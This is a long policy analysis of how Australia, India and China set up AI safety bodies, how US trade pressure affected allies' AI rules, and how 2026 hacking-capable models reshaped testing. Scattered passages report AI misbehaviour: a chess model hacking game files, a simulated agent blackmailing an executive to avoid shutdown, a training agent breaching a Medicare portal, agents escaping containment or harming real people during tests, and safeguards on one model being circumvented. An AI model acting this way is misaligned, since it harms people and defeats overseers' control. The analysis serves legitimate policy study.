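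*Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains how this was supposed to work. Existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields, such as medical devices or consumer protection, and tell the institute about any gaps in the law. The institute tests models and passes its findings to ministers, who can propose new rules. An arrangement like this can help a government write better laws, but ministers can also use it as a reason to keep postponing them.

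In *AI Safety Forum*, a July 2026 speech, assistant technology minister Charlton defended the approach as "faster rules, applied by regulators who already understand their sectors". This makes sense for a faulty diagnostic tool, which the medicines regulator already has the powers and expertise to deal with, but it works less well for frontier models, which don't belong to any one sector.

Ministers also promised more than the institute could deliver. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, by Ayres and Charlton, said the institute would be able "to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", but the plan only gave it the job of supporting the regulators who do this.

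### A wide remit and a small budget

The institute received A$29.8 million (about US$20 million) for its first four years, followed by A$7.9 million a year. Its budget of roughly US$5 million a year is slightly less than the South Korean institute's. *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) compares this funding with about A$460 million for the British institute in the 2025 spending review and A$11 million a year for Singapore's.

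Australia's institute is a branch of the industry department with four teams. One tracks new risks, one tests models, one advises government agencies, and one manages relations with regulators. A separate National AI Centre turns the institute's findings into guidance for businesses. Australia therefore keeps most AI promotion outside the institute, as Britain does.

Officials expected the Australian institute to be able to test frontier models in-house by 30 April 2026. In July Charlton said it was already testing them "with technical partners". The institute's web page names two partners, the national science agency CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. It is unclear how much testing the institute can do without them.

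The Australian institute's staff include people who previously worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind. In May it signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts to share methods and findings. The UK Government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* uses "security" in its headline, although the Australian institute has "Safety" in its name.

The institute's first publication, in August, was a study by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026). It examines the risks that arise when AI agents from different organisations interact. Charlton compared the problem to traffic, where drivers can all follow the rules and still end up in gridlock. One agent might also pass a malicious instruction or a false statement to others, and no single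 company could see the whole chain. Testing each agent alone would miss such failures.

### Loss of control, eight months later

Ayres and Charlton did not mention loss of control when they announced the institute. The plan mentioned artificial general intelligence once, as a future threat for the national security agencies to address with foreign partners. Judging only by these founding texts, Australia kept the word "safety" in the institute's name but gave it little work on risks that come from AI systems themselves.

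The emphasis was very different by July 2026, when Charlton called human control the "defining question of AI safety" and ranked misalignment above all other frontier risks. One example was a model that was losing at chess and hacked the files that stored the positions of the pieces. Another was an email agent in a simulation, which blackmailed an executive in 96% of trials after discovering that the executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair.

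The institute is also supporting a CSIRO project on how people can oversee and verify very capable AI systems. The project is better evidence than a speech because it needs staff and money. Charlton expected results by the end of the year.

When Charlton said researchers were discovering such behaviour in tests before it could appear "in the wild", the government did not know that an OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website in June.

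### The Medicare breach and a planned regulator

The website was a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent, a prototype in training, got around restrictions and entered a section that held private files, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI reported the incident to the government in September through a general inbox that staff checked once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese considered the direct effects minor but said a similar incident could be more serious elsewhere.

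The government had begun to return to legislation before it learned of the breach. In July Albanese announced national AI standards and a new Office of AI to draft them, with a bill expected in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The main subjects were energy use by data centres and payment for Australian creators. The following week, ministers published priorities for consumer safety. Fraser, a law academic at Queensland University of Technology, listed among them a "digital duty of care" for online services and rules for automated decisions by government agencies. None of the priorities on Fraser's list was specifically about dangerous frontier models.

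That changed on 10 November, when Albanese announced an AI safety regulator. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, lists what frontier developers would have to do:

- secure their models during development as well as after release
- let outsiders evaluate the models
- publish their safety frameworks
- report incidents to the government promptly

The first duty matters because the Medicare agent was still in training, a stage the EU's AI Act generally does not cover. Enforcement would still be hard if a company trained the model abroad.

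The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, and the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that refused them, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach, including one to consider making it a crime for developers not to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported that the recommendations also included a duty to report misaligned behaviour.

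Australia's institute would thus help enforce a law instead of serving as a substitute for one, similar to what Canada seems to be planning. The institute could then examine models whose developers did not want to cooperate, which the Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes cannot do.

Experts quoted in The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), a republished university press release, welcomed the plan but thought it incomplete. Chetan Arora, who works on requirements for AI agents, pointed out that a report comes only after a breach. Arora wanted every agent to have written limits on what it may do alone and a rule to stop when a system denies it access. Geoff Webb wanted the law to make clear that developers and users are liable for what their systems do.

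The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people qualified to test the models. The institute's original budget was meant for research and advice, so mandatory assessments of every frontier developer would probably require much more money. Parliament has not passed the law, and the government has already abandoned one set of mandatory rules.

### India's network of universities

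India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute as part of the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme to build up the country's AI industry. The institute has a hub-and-spoke structure, in which universities and other partners do much of the research. India is not a member of the international network of institutes.

The Indian government wanted research that used Indian data and covered the country's many languages and social groups. Projects under the mission's "Safe and Trusted AI" heading dealt with bias, deepfakes, privacy and methods for removing learned information from a model, and had little to do with weapons or AI agents escaping human control. This work could find harms that testers in London or San Francisco would miss, such as a model that is biased in Hindi or Tamil but not in English.

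The cabinet's 2024 budget for the mission gave "Safe and Trusted AI" about ₹205 million (US$2.5 million), or 0.2% of the total of ₹103.7 billion over five years, but the cabinet set the budget before the government announced the institute.

In its AI governance guidelines of November 2025, the Indian government concluded that the country did not need a separate AI law for the time being. One of the guidelines' seven principles was "innovation over restraint". The guidelines assigned the institute to test systems, do research and advise on standards, but gave it no power to punish companies. They also listed loss of control among the risks, although most of India's projects were about other subjects.

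India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit's seven themes included "Safe and Trusted AI", which is the institute's field, as well as inclusion and economic development. India's institute has focused on local harms and inclusion from the beginning, so the priorities at the summit do not show that its mandate changed.

### Kenya and China

Kenya belongs to the Network but has no testing institute comparable to those of the other members. Its national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 concentrates on infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Because Kenya has no such institute, its case is not evidence of whether governments that founded institutes later avoid safety in their mandates.

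China chose a network of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose members include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It presented the association in Paris in February 2025, around the time of the summit. The association represents China in discussions with foreign institutes, but it is not a government testing office like Britain's.

Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", while its English name reverses the order. The Chinese word for safety, "anquan", also means security, so the name can be read either way. Foreign readers could easily infer a stronger commitment to safety from the English name than the Chinese one supports.

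### What the late founders show

The table compares how governments presented the new bodies when they announced them.

| Body | Safety framing | Security framing | Competitiveness framing | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: AI Safety Institute, January 2025 | Strong, with a focus on local harms | Weak | Strong; part of a programme to build the AI industry | Not prominent; in the guidelines of November 2025 |
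| China: AI Safety and Development Association, February 2025 | In the name | Possible; same Chinese word | "Development" in the name | Unclear |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute, November 2025 | Strong | Weak; one mention of "malign uses" | Adoption and productivity | Not mentioned; central by July 2026 |
| Australia: planned AI safety regulator, November 2026 | Strong | Strong; breaches and cyber safeguards | Weak; public trust so that Australia benefits | Covered through incident reports |

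None of these governments avoided the word "safety", but very few cases can test whether the British and American renamings influenced other countries. India and China acted before or around the time of the British renaming, and months before the American one, so they could hardly have been reacting to both. Only Australia founded an institute after both renamings, and the regulator is a second decision by the same government.

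Even Australia was not entirely free in choosing its institute's name. It had signed the Seoul declaration in 2024, and officials presented the institute as a way to reaffirm that commitment. The government also used "keeping Australians safe" as a slogan for its policies on online abuse and consumer protection, so the word "safety" appealed at home for reasons that had little to do with the debate about frontier AI.

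Decisions about laws show the change in political mood in 2025 more clearly than the founding of institutes does. Australia dropped its mandatory guardrails and India decided against a general AI law, but both still set up institutes. An institute without powers costs little and requires nothing of companies, so even a government that wants to avoid regulation can found one. The planned Australian regulator would be much stronger evidence of support for safety, because companies would have to open their models to testers and could face penalties. However, the plan followed a breach of the government's own website, so it is better evidence of that incident's effect than of the political mood when Australia founded its institute.

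## United States pressure on allies' AI rules and safety work

In November and early December 2025, Australia dropped its planned AI guardrails, India decided against a general AI law, and the European Commission proposed delaying part of the AI Act. The Trump administration had spent the year telling other governments to regulate technology less, and had threatened some of them with tariffs. The timing alone doesn't prove that the threats led to these decisions.

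Most of the threats, however, were about digital services taxes and platform laws. Governments charge these taxes on the revenue that large online companies earn in their countries. The platform laws include the EU's Digital Services Act and its Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can treat competitors. A concession on these taxes or laws would not necessarily affect AI rules or the institutes that test AI.

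### The speech in Paris

Vice President JD Vance made the broadest demand at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry and asked for more of a "deregulatory flavor" in the discussions, according to The Hill's *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit* (2025). He also said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that welcomed the speech, quotes this line as a sign that American priorities had changed.

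On the day of the speech, the Commission announced that it would probably withdraw its proposal on AI liability, and three days later Britain took "safety" out of its institute's name. The speech is unlikely to have caused either decision. The liability proposal already had little support, and the British announcement included a new team with the Home Office, which would have taken longer than three days to arrange. But the Commission and the British government could have guessed beforehand what the new administration wanted, so American influence is still possible.

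### The letter against the EU's code

Washington made its clearest demand about AI safety rules in April 2025, when the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) reported that the mission opposed adopting the code in its current form and also sent the letter to several European governments. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reported a stronger demand, saying the Americans wanted the code withdrawn and called it "excessively burdensome".

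The Commission refused and published the code that July. The duties on general-purpose models began in August as planned. The final code still covered loss of control and other severe risks.

The letter may have softened the code without stopping it. A month before Bloomberg's report, Fortune (2025) reported that European lawmakers who had helped shape the AI Act feared the Commission was diluting the rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. But a critic quoted by Kroet and Genovese blamed the Commission's own "obsession" with simplification and competitiveness for giving the companies' lobbyists access.

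American companies did not all share their government's view. Meta said in February that it would not sign the current draft, but in May an EU official told Kroet and Genovese that American companies were still "very proactive" in the drafting and had not pulled back because of the change of administration. Most major developers later signed. The US government was therefore asking for more than many of the companies it was defending wanted, which probably made its demand easier to refuse.

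### Tariff threats over taxes and platforms

The administration's main legal tool in these disputes is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. If American officials investigate a foreign practice and find it unreasonable or discriminatory, the president can impose tariffs or other penalties. DW reports that Trump turned to these investigations after the Supreme Court struck down the near-global tariffs of 2025.

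In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) warned that European service companies, including SAP, DHL and Mistral AI, could face fees or restrictions (Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). The threat could have hurt Mistral, one of Europe's few frontier AI developers, but the dispute was over digital taxes and the regulation of technology companies. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries planning new digital services taxes (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).

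The dispute over platforms became much worse in July. Twenty-five American lawmakers asked for trade investigations (Foo, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*, 2026), naming the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the fine created uncertainty for the EU–US trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). The next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation and predicted that the EU would have to reverse its fines entirely (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

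By April 2026, the EU had agreed to discuss the Digital Markets Act with Washington but was still enforcing it. Greer said that month that Washington was discussing the law with the Commission "really for the first time ever". ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes the remark. ITIF is a think tank that wants Washington to use trade penalties if the talks fail.

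Few, if any, of the formal US trade cases appear to concern AI safety rules. USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* lists cases on forced labour, manufacturing capacity, China's earlier trade commitments and Brazil's digital trade. In November 2026 USTR proposed tariffs after finding against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). The proposed rate for EU goods is 15%, and public comments are due by 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026).

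The AI Act could still be drawn into the dispute over platforms. The AI Office now supervises some products that also come under the Digital Services Act, including ChatGPT. In July, Trump complained about European fines on American companies in general, which would include a fine on OpenAI or Google under the AI Act. The commissioners who would have to approve such a fine know this, so the threats may discourage AI enforcement even though they were not about the AI Act.

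### South Korea and Canada

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act a month before Trump took office, so Washington had a specific AI law to object to. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act* (2025), a US Commerce Department market guide, called the law both an opportunity and "a potential regulatory challenge" for American companies. It only encouraged them to send comments to the Korean science ministry.

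The November 2025 trade deal was more demanding on other subjects. Under the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), the United States would cap several tariffs on Korean goods at 15%. Both governments promised that American companies would not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers in digital services policy, including online platform rules and network usage fees, which internet providers charge online services for carrying their traffic. They also promised to ease data transfers across borders. The fact sheet does not name the AI Basic Act, although Washington could try to stretch the phrase "laws and policies concerning digital services" to cover it.

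The threats continued after the deal. According to The Daily Torch (2026), an advocacy site, American officials repeatedly warned in December that they might open a Section 301 case if South Korea pursued laws that harmed American technology companies. USTR's list also includes a petition about South Korea's treatment of Coupang, an online retailer.

The AI Basic Act nevertheless took effect on schedule in January 2026. The International Trade Administration's later guide, *South Korea AI Basic Act*, explains how American companies can comply and does not call for any changes by South Korea. It describes the law as "flexible" and contrasts it with the EU's more prescriptive rules. Foreign companies may have to appoint a representative in South Korea if, for example, they have at least a million daily users there or 10 billion won (US$6.6 million) in yearly revenue from AI services. The largest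 American developers would probably meet at least one of these thresholds.

South Korea has been lenient with companies. During the first year, the ministry generally defers both investigations and fines, except where AI causes serious harm such as loss of life. American pressure is one possible reason. But according to the 2025 guide, the science minister "reaffirmed" in April of that year that the government wanted minimum regulation. Trump announced the "reciprocal" tariffs the same month, so the date alone doesn't rule out American influence, but the minister was repeating an existing position. Korean startups were also asking for leniency.

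Canada had no AI law for Washington to oppose when Trump took office, because its AI bill had lapsed two weeks earlier, in January 2025. In June 2025, after Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, Canada announced that it would drop the tax. This is the clearest case of a US threat working, though the dispute had nothing to do with AI safety. Canada has since promised its AI safety institute more money and announced a digital regulator. Washington may object more to the regulator than it did to the institute, which has no power over American companies.

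### What the technology agreements ask of the institutes

The Technology Prosperity Deals address AI safety bodies more directly than the other agreements do. The United States signed them with Britain in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea in late October. Each has a clause on cooperation between the American center and the partner's institute, and they also cover subjects such as quantum computing and 6G networks. AIP (2025) describes the Asian deals as very similar to the British one, so the United States may have started from a common draft.

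The table uses the signed texts for Britain (the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*) and Japan (the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, 2025). For South Korea, it uses the White House's own summary, *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025).

| Clause on the institutes | Britain | Japan | South Korea (US summary) |
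|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the partnership | "Advancing" | "Advancing and refocusing" | "Refocusing" |
| Shared mission | Secure AI innovation | AI innovation in a secure and trustworthy ecosystem | Not mentioned |
| Measurement and standards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understanding advanced models | Yes | Yes, with applications in particular sectors | Not mentioned |
| Adoption of AI | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
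| Exchange of staff | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

All three clauses emphasise metrology, the science of measurement, and industry standards. The British and Japanese clauses do not mention misuse or loss of control, though the British phrase "improving understanding of the most advanced model capabilities" could cover tests of dangerous abilities. Japan may have asked for its clause to mention particular sectors, since its institute already had working groups on healthcare and robotics.

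White House summaries of these deals describe a larger change than the signed texts do. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) announced that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between the two institutes, but the signed clause does not use the word "refocus". The summary of the Japanese deal leaves out the work on advanced models, so the Korean text may also contain more than its summary suggests. Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* lists "safety standards" among the Korean deal's AI plans.

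None of the agreements is legally binding, and the British and Japanese ones state that they do not commit anyone to spending money. South Korea and the United States agreed in February 2026 to set up a working group to carry out their agreement (The Asia Business Daily (2026)).

The agreements may help explain why the Network replaced "safety" with "measurement" in its title weeks after Japan and South Korea signed. Britain reportedly led the calls for the change, but the United States had already persuaded three of the other nine members to accept measurement and standards as the basis for working with its center. American influence on the new name is therefore more likely than the public account of the meeting suggests, although no official has confirmed it.

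There is much less sign that the clauses have shifted the institutes' own work toward standards. Since the signing, Japan's institute has dropped its separate standards team, South Korea's has tested models for dangerous abilities, and Britain's has continued to study loss of control. If the clauses had redirected these institutes, most of their new staff and projects would probably be in standards.

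Governments also have their own reasons to want standards, such as saving exporters from repeated tests. In June 2026 South Korea's standards agency signed an agreement on early work towards AI standards with its counterparts in Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada, but not the United States (Hong, 2026, *South Korea Partners with 4 Nations*).

### The suspended British deal

Unlike the Japanese agreement, the British one takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a wider trade deal with the United States. The United States suspended the British agreement in December 2025, three months after signing, and American officials cited this condition (Xinhua's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025)).

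The United States complained about Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and food standards, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). British ministers insisted they would not negotiate away digital regulation or tax. They also wanted to resume talks quickly (Free Malaysia Today, *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal*, 2025).

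The suspension meant that a dispute over food and taxes could, at least formally, hold up cooperation on AI testing. It probably did little practical damage to Britain's institute, since the deal gave it no money and its agreements with American developers are separate. But officials in other countries may have learned that joint work with the American center depends on trade relations in general, which is a reason to build links with other partners as well.

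### Chips and models

American companies make most of the advanced chips and models that allies want, which could give Washington more influence than tariffs do. South Korea plans to buy 10,000 Nvidia processors, and the Japanese and Korean institutes need American developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. The US government can restrict foreign access, as it did with its export control on an Anthropic model in June 2026.

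The signed British and Japanese texts do not make this access depend on weaker AI rules. They present American technology mainly as an export. Japan agreed to promote exports of the "full stack" of AI products from both countries, including chips, models, applications and "related standards", and to help enforce controls on sensitive technology. It also welcomed "Pax Silica", an American initiative on technology and economic security, in a statement published by its foreign ministry.

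American influence is likely to be slow and commercial. Once hospitals and banks in Tokyo use American models, it is cheaper for Japan to accept American test methods than to require different ones. Even without any threat from Washington, that could narrow what Japan's AI safety institute tests, especially if the American methods concentrate on performance and security.

### Whether the pressure changed the AI Act

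The Digital Omnibus is the most likely case of American pressure succeeding. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) reported in November that the Commission was proposing a pause "amid intense pressure from big tech companies and the US government". The Catalan newspaper Ara also linked the proposal to Trump's tariff threats. The strongest evidence is a senior official's remark to the Financial Times, reported by TechRound, that Brussels was "engaging" with Washington about revising the Act. Nolan's *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (2025) relied on the same Financial Times report, so it and the TechRound article are not independent evidence.

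The Commission gave other reasons. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said it wanted to give companies legal certainty while the technical standards were missing (Euronews, 2025). Asked about American pressure, spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU listened to concerns but a third country could not decide for it. He said the impetus had come from industry and the member states instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025). Governments rarely like to admit yielding to foreign pressure, so these denials prove little by themselves.

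The order of events partly supports the Commission. Its competitiveness agenda cannot have been a response to Trump, because it grew out of the Draghi report, which was published before he won the 2024 election. But the decision to propose a delay to the AI Act came after months of American complaints, so that proposal could have been a response to him.

The contents of the EU's omnibus suggest that it was not written to satisfy Washington. In April 2025 the US government criticized the rules for general-purpose models, which mainly affect American developers. The omnibus kept those rules and instead postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as several European governments had wanted. The delay also benefits American companies that sell hiring or credit tools.

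The EU would probably have delayed the high-risk rules even without American pressure, because the standards were late and enough governments wanted more time. The pressure may have brought the proposal forward or made it easier to pass. It could also have made the rules for general-purpose models harder to weaken. Euronews reported in September 2025 that some people feared the Commission would give in to the United States, and weakening the rules that Washington had singled out would have seemed to confirm that fear.

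American influence is harder to identify in Japan because its government wanted much the same things as Washington. Japan's AI law already promoted the technology and had no fines, so the United States had little to ask for. The institute's draft missions of April 2026 resemble the agreement made six months earlier, but Japan had combined safety with competitiveness since 2024, so the agreement probably reinforced a choice it had already made.

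### Washington's message after September 2026

With the September 2026 accord, Trump accepted part of the allies' argument, that AI developers need internal controls and audits. The EU's code also asks many developers to let outsiders test their models. The accord makes it harder for American officials to call such checks too burdensome. They can still object to the EU's fines, because the accord relies on companies to police themselves.

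The United States has changed its behaviour towards its allies less. In November it stayed out of the Paris Declaration, although the declaration is non-binding and covers the same kinds of incidents that led to the accord. It has been more open with China, its main rival, proposing in September that the two countries notify each other of serious AI accidents.

Fear of American retaliation may also continue to affect decisions even if the United States makes no new threats, and could be one reason the Commission is hesitant to regulate AI more strongly.

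The AI Office has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that escaped containment. Both companies have promised Trump better internal controls. If the Commission finds that one of them broke European law because its controls failed, Washington will have to decide whether to defend the company, as it defended Google in July, or accept that the EU is enforcing something close to what Trump asked for.

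## How the hacking-capable models of 2026 changed what the institutes test

Governments may talk more about AI security than they did in 2024 for political reasons, namely American pressure and the drive for competitiveness. Another possible reason is that AI models became much better at hacking. If so, the institutes would have tested for hacking ability under any government, and the change would be a response to a growing risk rather than drift. Dates help to separate the two explanations, because a model released in April 2026 could not have caused a decision made in 2025.

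### From three runs in ten to all twelve

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it within a week. The institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was the first to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimates that people would need about 20 hours for the same attack. The model also completed 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

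OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of the institute's simulated attacks, so the gains were not limited to one company (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The institute also had to shorten its estimate of how long hacking ability takes to double, from eight months in November 2025 (almost a threefold increase in a year) to 4.7 months by February 2026 (almost sixfold). Both new models then exceeded the faster trend, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports.

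Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites sceptics who doubted that Mythos was exceptional because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. The simulated network was also small and weakly defended, and the British institute said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended one.

In December the AI Security Institute published the results of a harder test in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The target was a simulated company network that had passed a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The model had its safeguards off, faced no security team, and got a head start from a setup error, so the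 result doesn't mean that any customer could use the public version to attack a real company. But it greatly weakens the argument that security work in 2026 was only a political fashion. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

### The responses in Asia and Europe

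Japan's second AI plan, of 14 July 2026, includes a cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield. According to the Cabinet Office, the government will send warnings to operators of critical infrastructure, start new protective measures in fields such as finance, and use frontier models to search its own systems for weaknesses. The same passage gives Japan's AI Safety Institute the job of evaluating how well models can hack. The institute has only a small part in the package, most of which is about defending computers.

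Two days later, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced that the country would build its own cybersecurity model by the end of the year. Developers would train existing Korean models on security data (Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*). Public bodies would use the new model first. Bae also said that a frontier model comparable to Mythos would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's newest processors, at a cost of roughly 3.5 trillion won (Lee (2026), in *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*), almost 400 times the yearly budget of South Korea's AI Safety Institute.

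In July the minister had not yet persuaded the finance officials to fund the processors, but the draft budget for 2027 included them. A dangerous new model seems to have led South Korea to increase its spending on building AI far more than its spending on testing AI.

France's Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, an advisory council on AI and digital policy, responded within weeks of the Mythos announcement with *IA et cybersécurité* (2026). The council suspected that developers advertise the danger of their models partly to impress investors, but it warned that France knew far less about such models than Britain, the United States and China. It wanted Europe to build up its ability to evaluate models, with INESIA at the centre. INESIA's first technical report, eight months later, was about hacking.

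The EU's most practical step was to have its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, test Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The AI Office did not need a new mandate to deal with the risk, because its Code of Practice had covered offensive hacking since July 2025.

### Who gets to test the models

An institute without legal powers can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, almost all of them American, according to the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique. Britain's institute could test it, and also helped test the safeguards of the next model, Fable 5, before its launch.

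Waiting for the public release solves only part of the problem. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, and only a small group of trusted partners received Mythos 5. Any institute can buy access to Fable 5 and try to get around its safeguards, but it needs Anthropic's help to find out what the model can do without them.

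Open-weight models are an alternative. Britain's AI Security Institute found that they were only four to seven months behind, but warned that its comparison could not predict whether they would match the latest jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Even a developer willing to help the institutes may be unable to do so. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

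The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that older and weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it also reported that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

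| Date in June and July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government bars all foreign nationals; Anthropic turns both models off |
| 26 June | The US government lets a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The US government lifts the controls, after 18 days |
| 1 July | Anthropic announces that access to both models is back |

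The order applied to allies and rivals alike, including Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy, despite their agreements to share intelligence with Washington (The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026)). Anthropic did not mention an exception for the British institute, which had spent the previous weeks testing Fable 5. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, while Anthropic was still discussing its foreign partners with the government.

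As well as imposing controls on Anthropic, Washington asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. If they build one, Washington could cut off foreigners in future without cutting off American customers, which would make such an order much less disruptive.

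After the dispute, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models, technical staff to help with testing, and significant computing power. It made these promises only to American agencies, so the US center may learn more about new models while most other institutes are still waiting for an invitation.

Allied governments reacted by talking about "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that a foreign government cannot switch off. Martindale (2026) reported in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* that European and Canadian leaders worried American rules could suddenly stop their projects. Ha Jung-woo, vice chairman of South Korea's presidential AI council, warned in August that the controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Japan's July plan set the goals of "AI Sovereignty" and avoiding too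 much dependence on any one country or company. The cabinet adopted it only two weeks after the controls ended, so officials were probably already working on the idea.

A frontier model built in Seoul or Tokyo would give the local institute at least one powerful model it could examine fully, but the institute would learn little from it about the American models that local hospitals and banks use.

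### Do hacking tests crowd out loss of control?

The risks of hacking and loss of control overlap because an AI system would probably have to break into other computers to escape its operators. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue that governments should examine Mythos for loss of control risk as well as criminal misuse.

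One of the British institute's hacking tests produced some of the best evidence so far about agents that exceed their instructions. During the test, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests, limited the agents' internet access and began to monitor them in real time. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

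But the testers only learned this because something went wrong. A hacking test normally measures whether a model can carry out an attack when told to. Researchers studying loss of control also need to know whether the model would attack without being told to and whether anyone would notice in time, and even hundreds of hacking tests could reveal little about either.

In Britain, this other work continues alongside hacking tests. A day after the December hacking report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), which found that it is getting harder in many respects for overseers to catch an AI agent that misbehaves. They track this in their tests of unreleased models.

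The smaller institutes have less room to work on both hacking and loss of control. South Korea's six evaluators do some of each. The Japanese and French institutes have taken on hacking tests but have no visible programme on loss of control. Neither had one before Mythos, so the hacking tests did not replace one, but they will use the specialists and computing power that such a programme would need.

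### Which came first, the models or the language

| Period | AI models | Politics and competitiveness | Security language and work |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | No model completes an expert-level hacking task | Paris summit; Vance's speech | France founds INESIA; Britain renames its institute |
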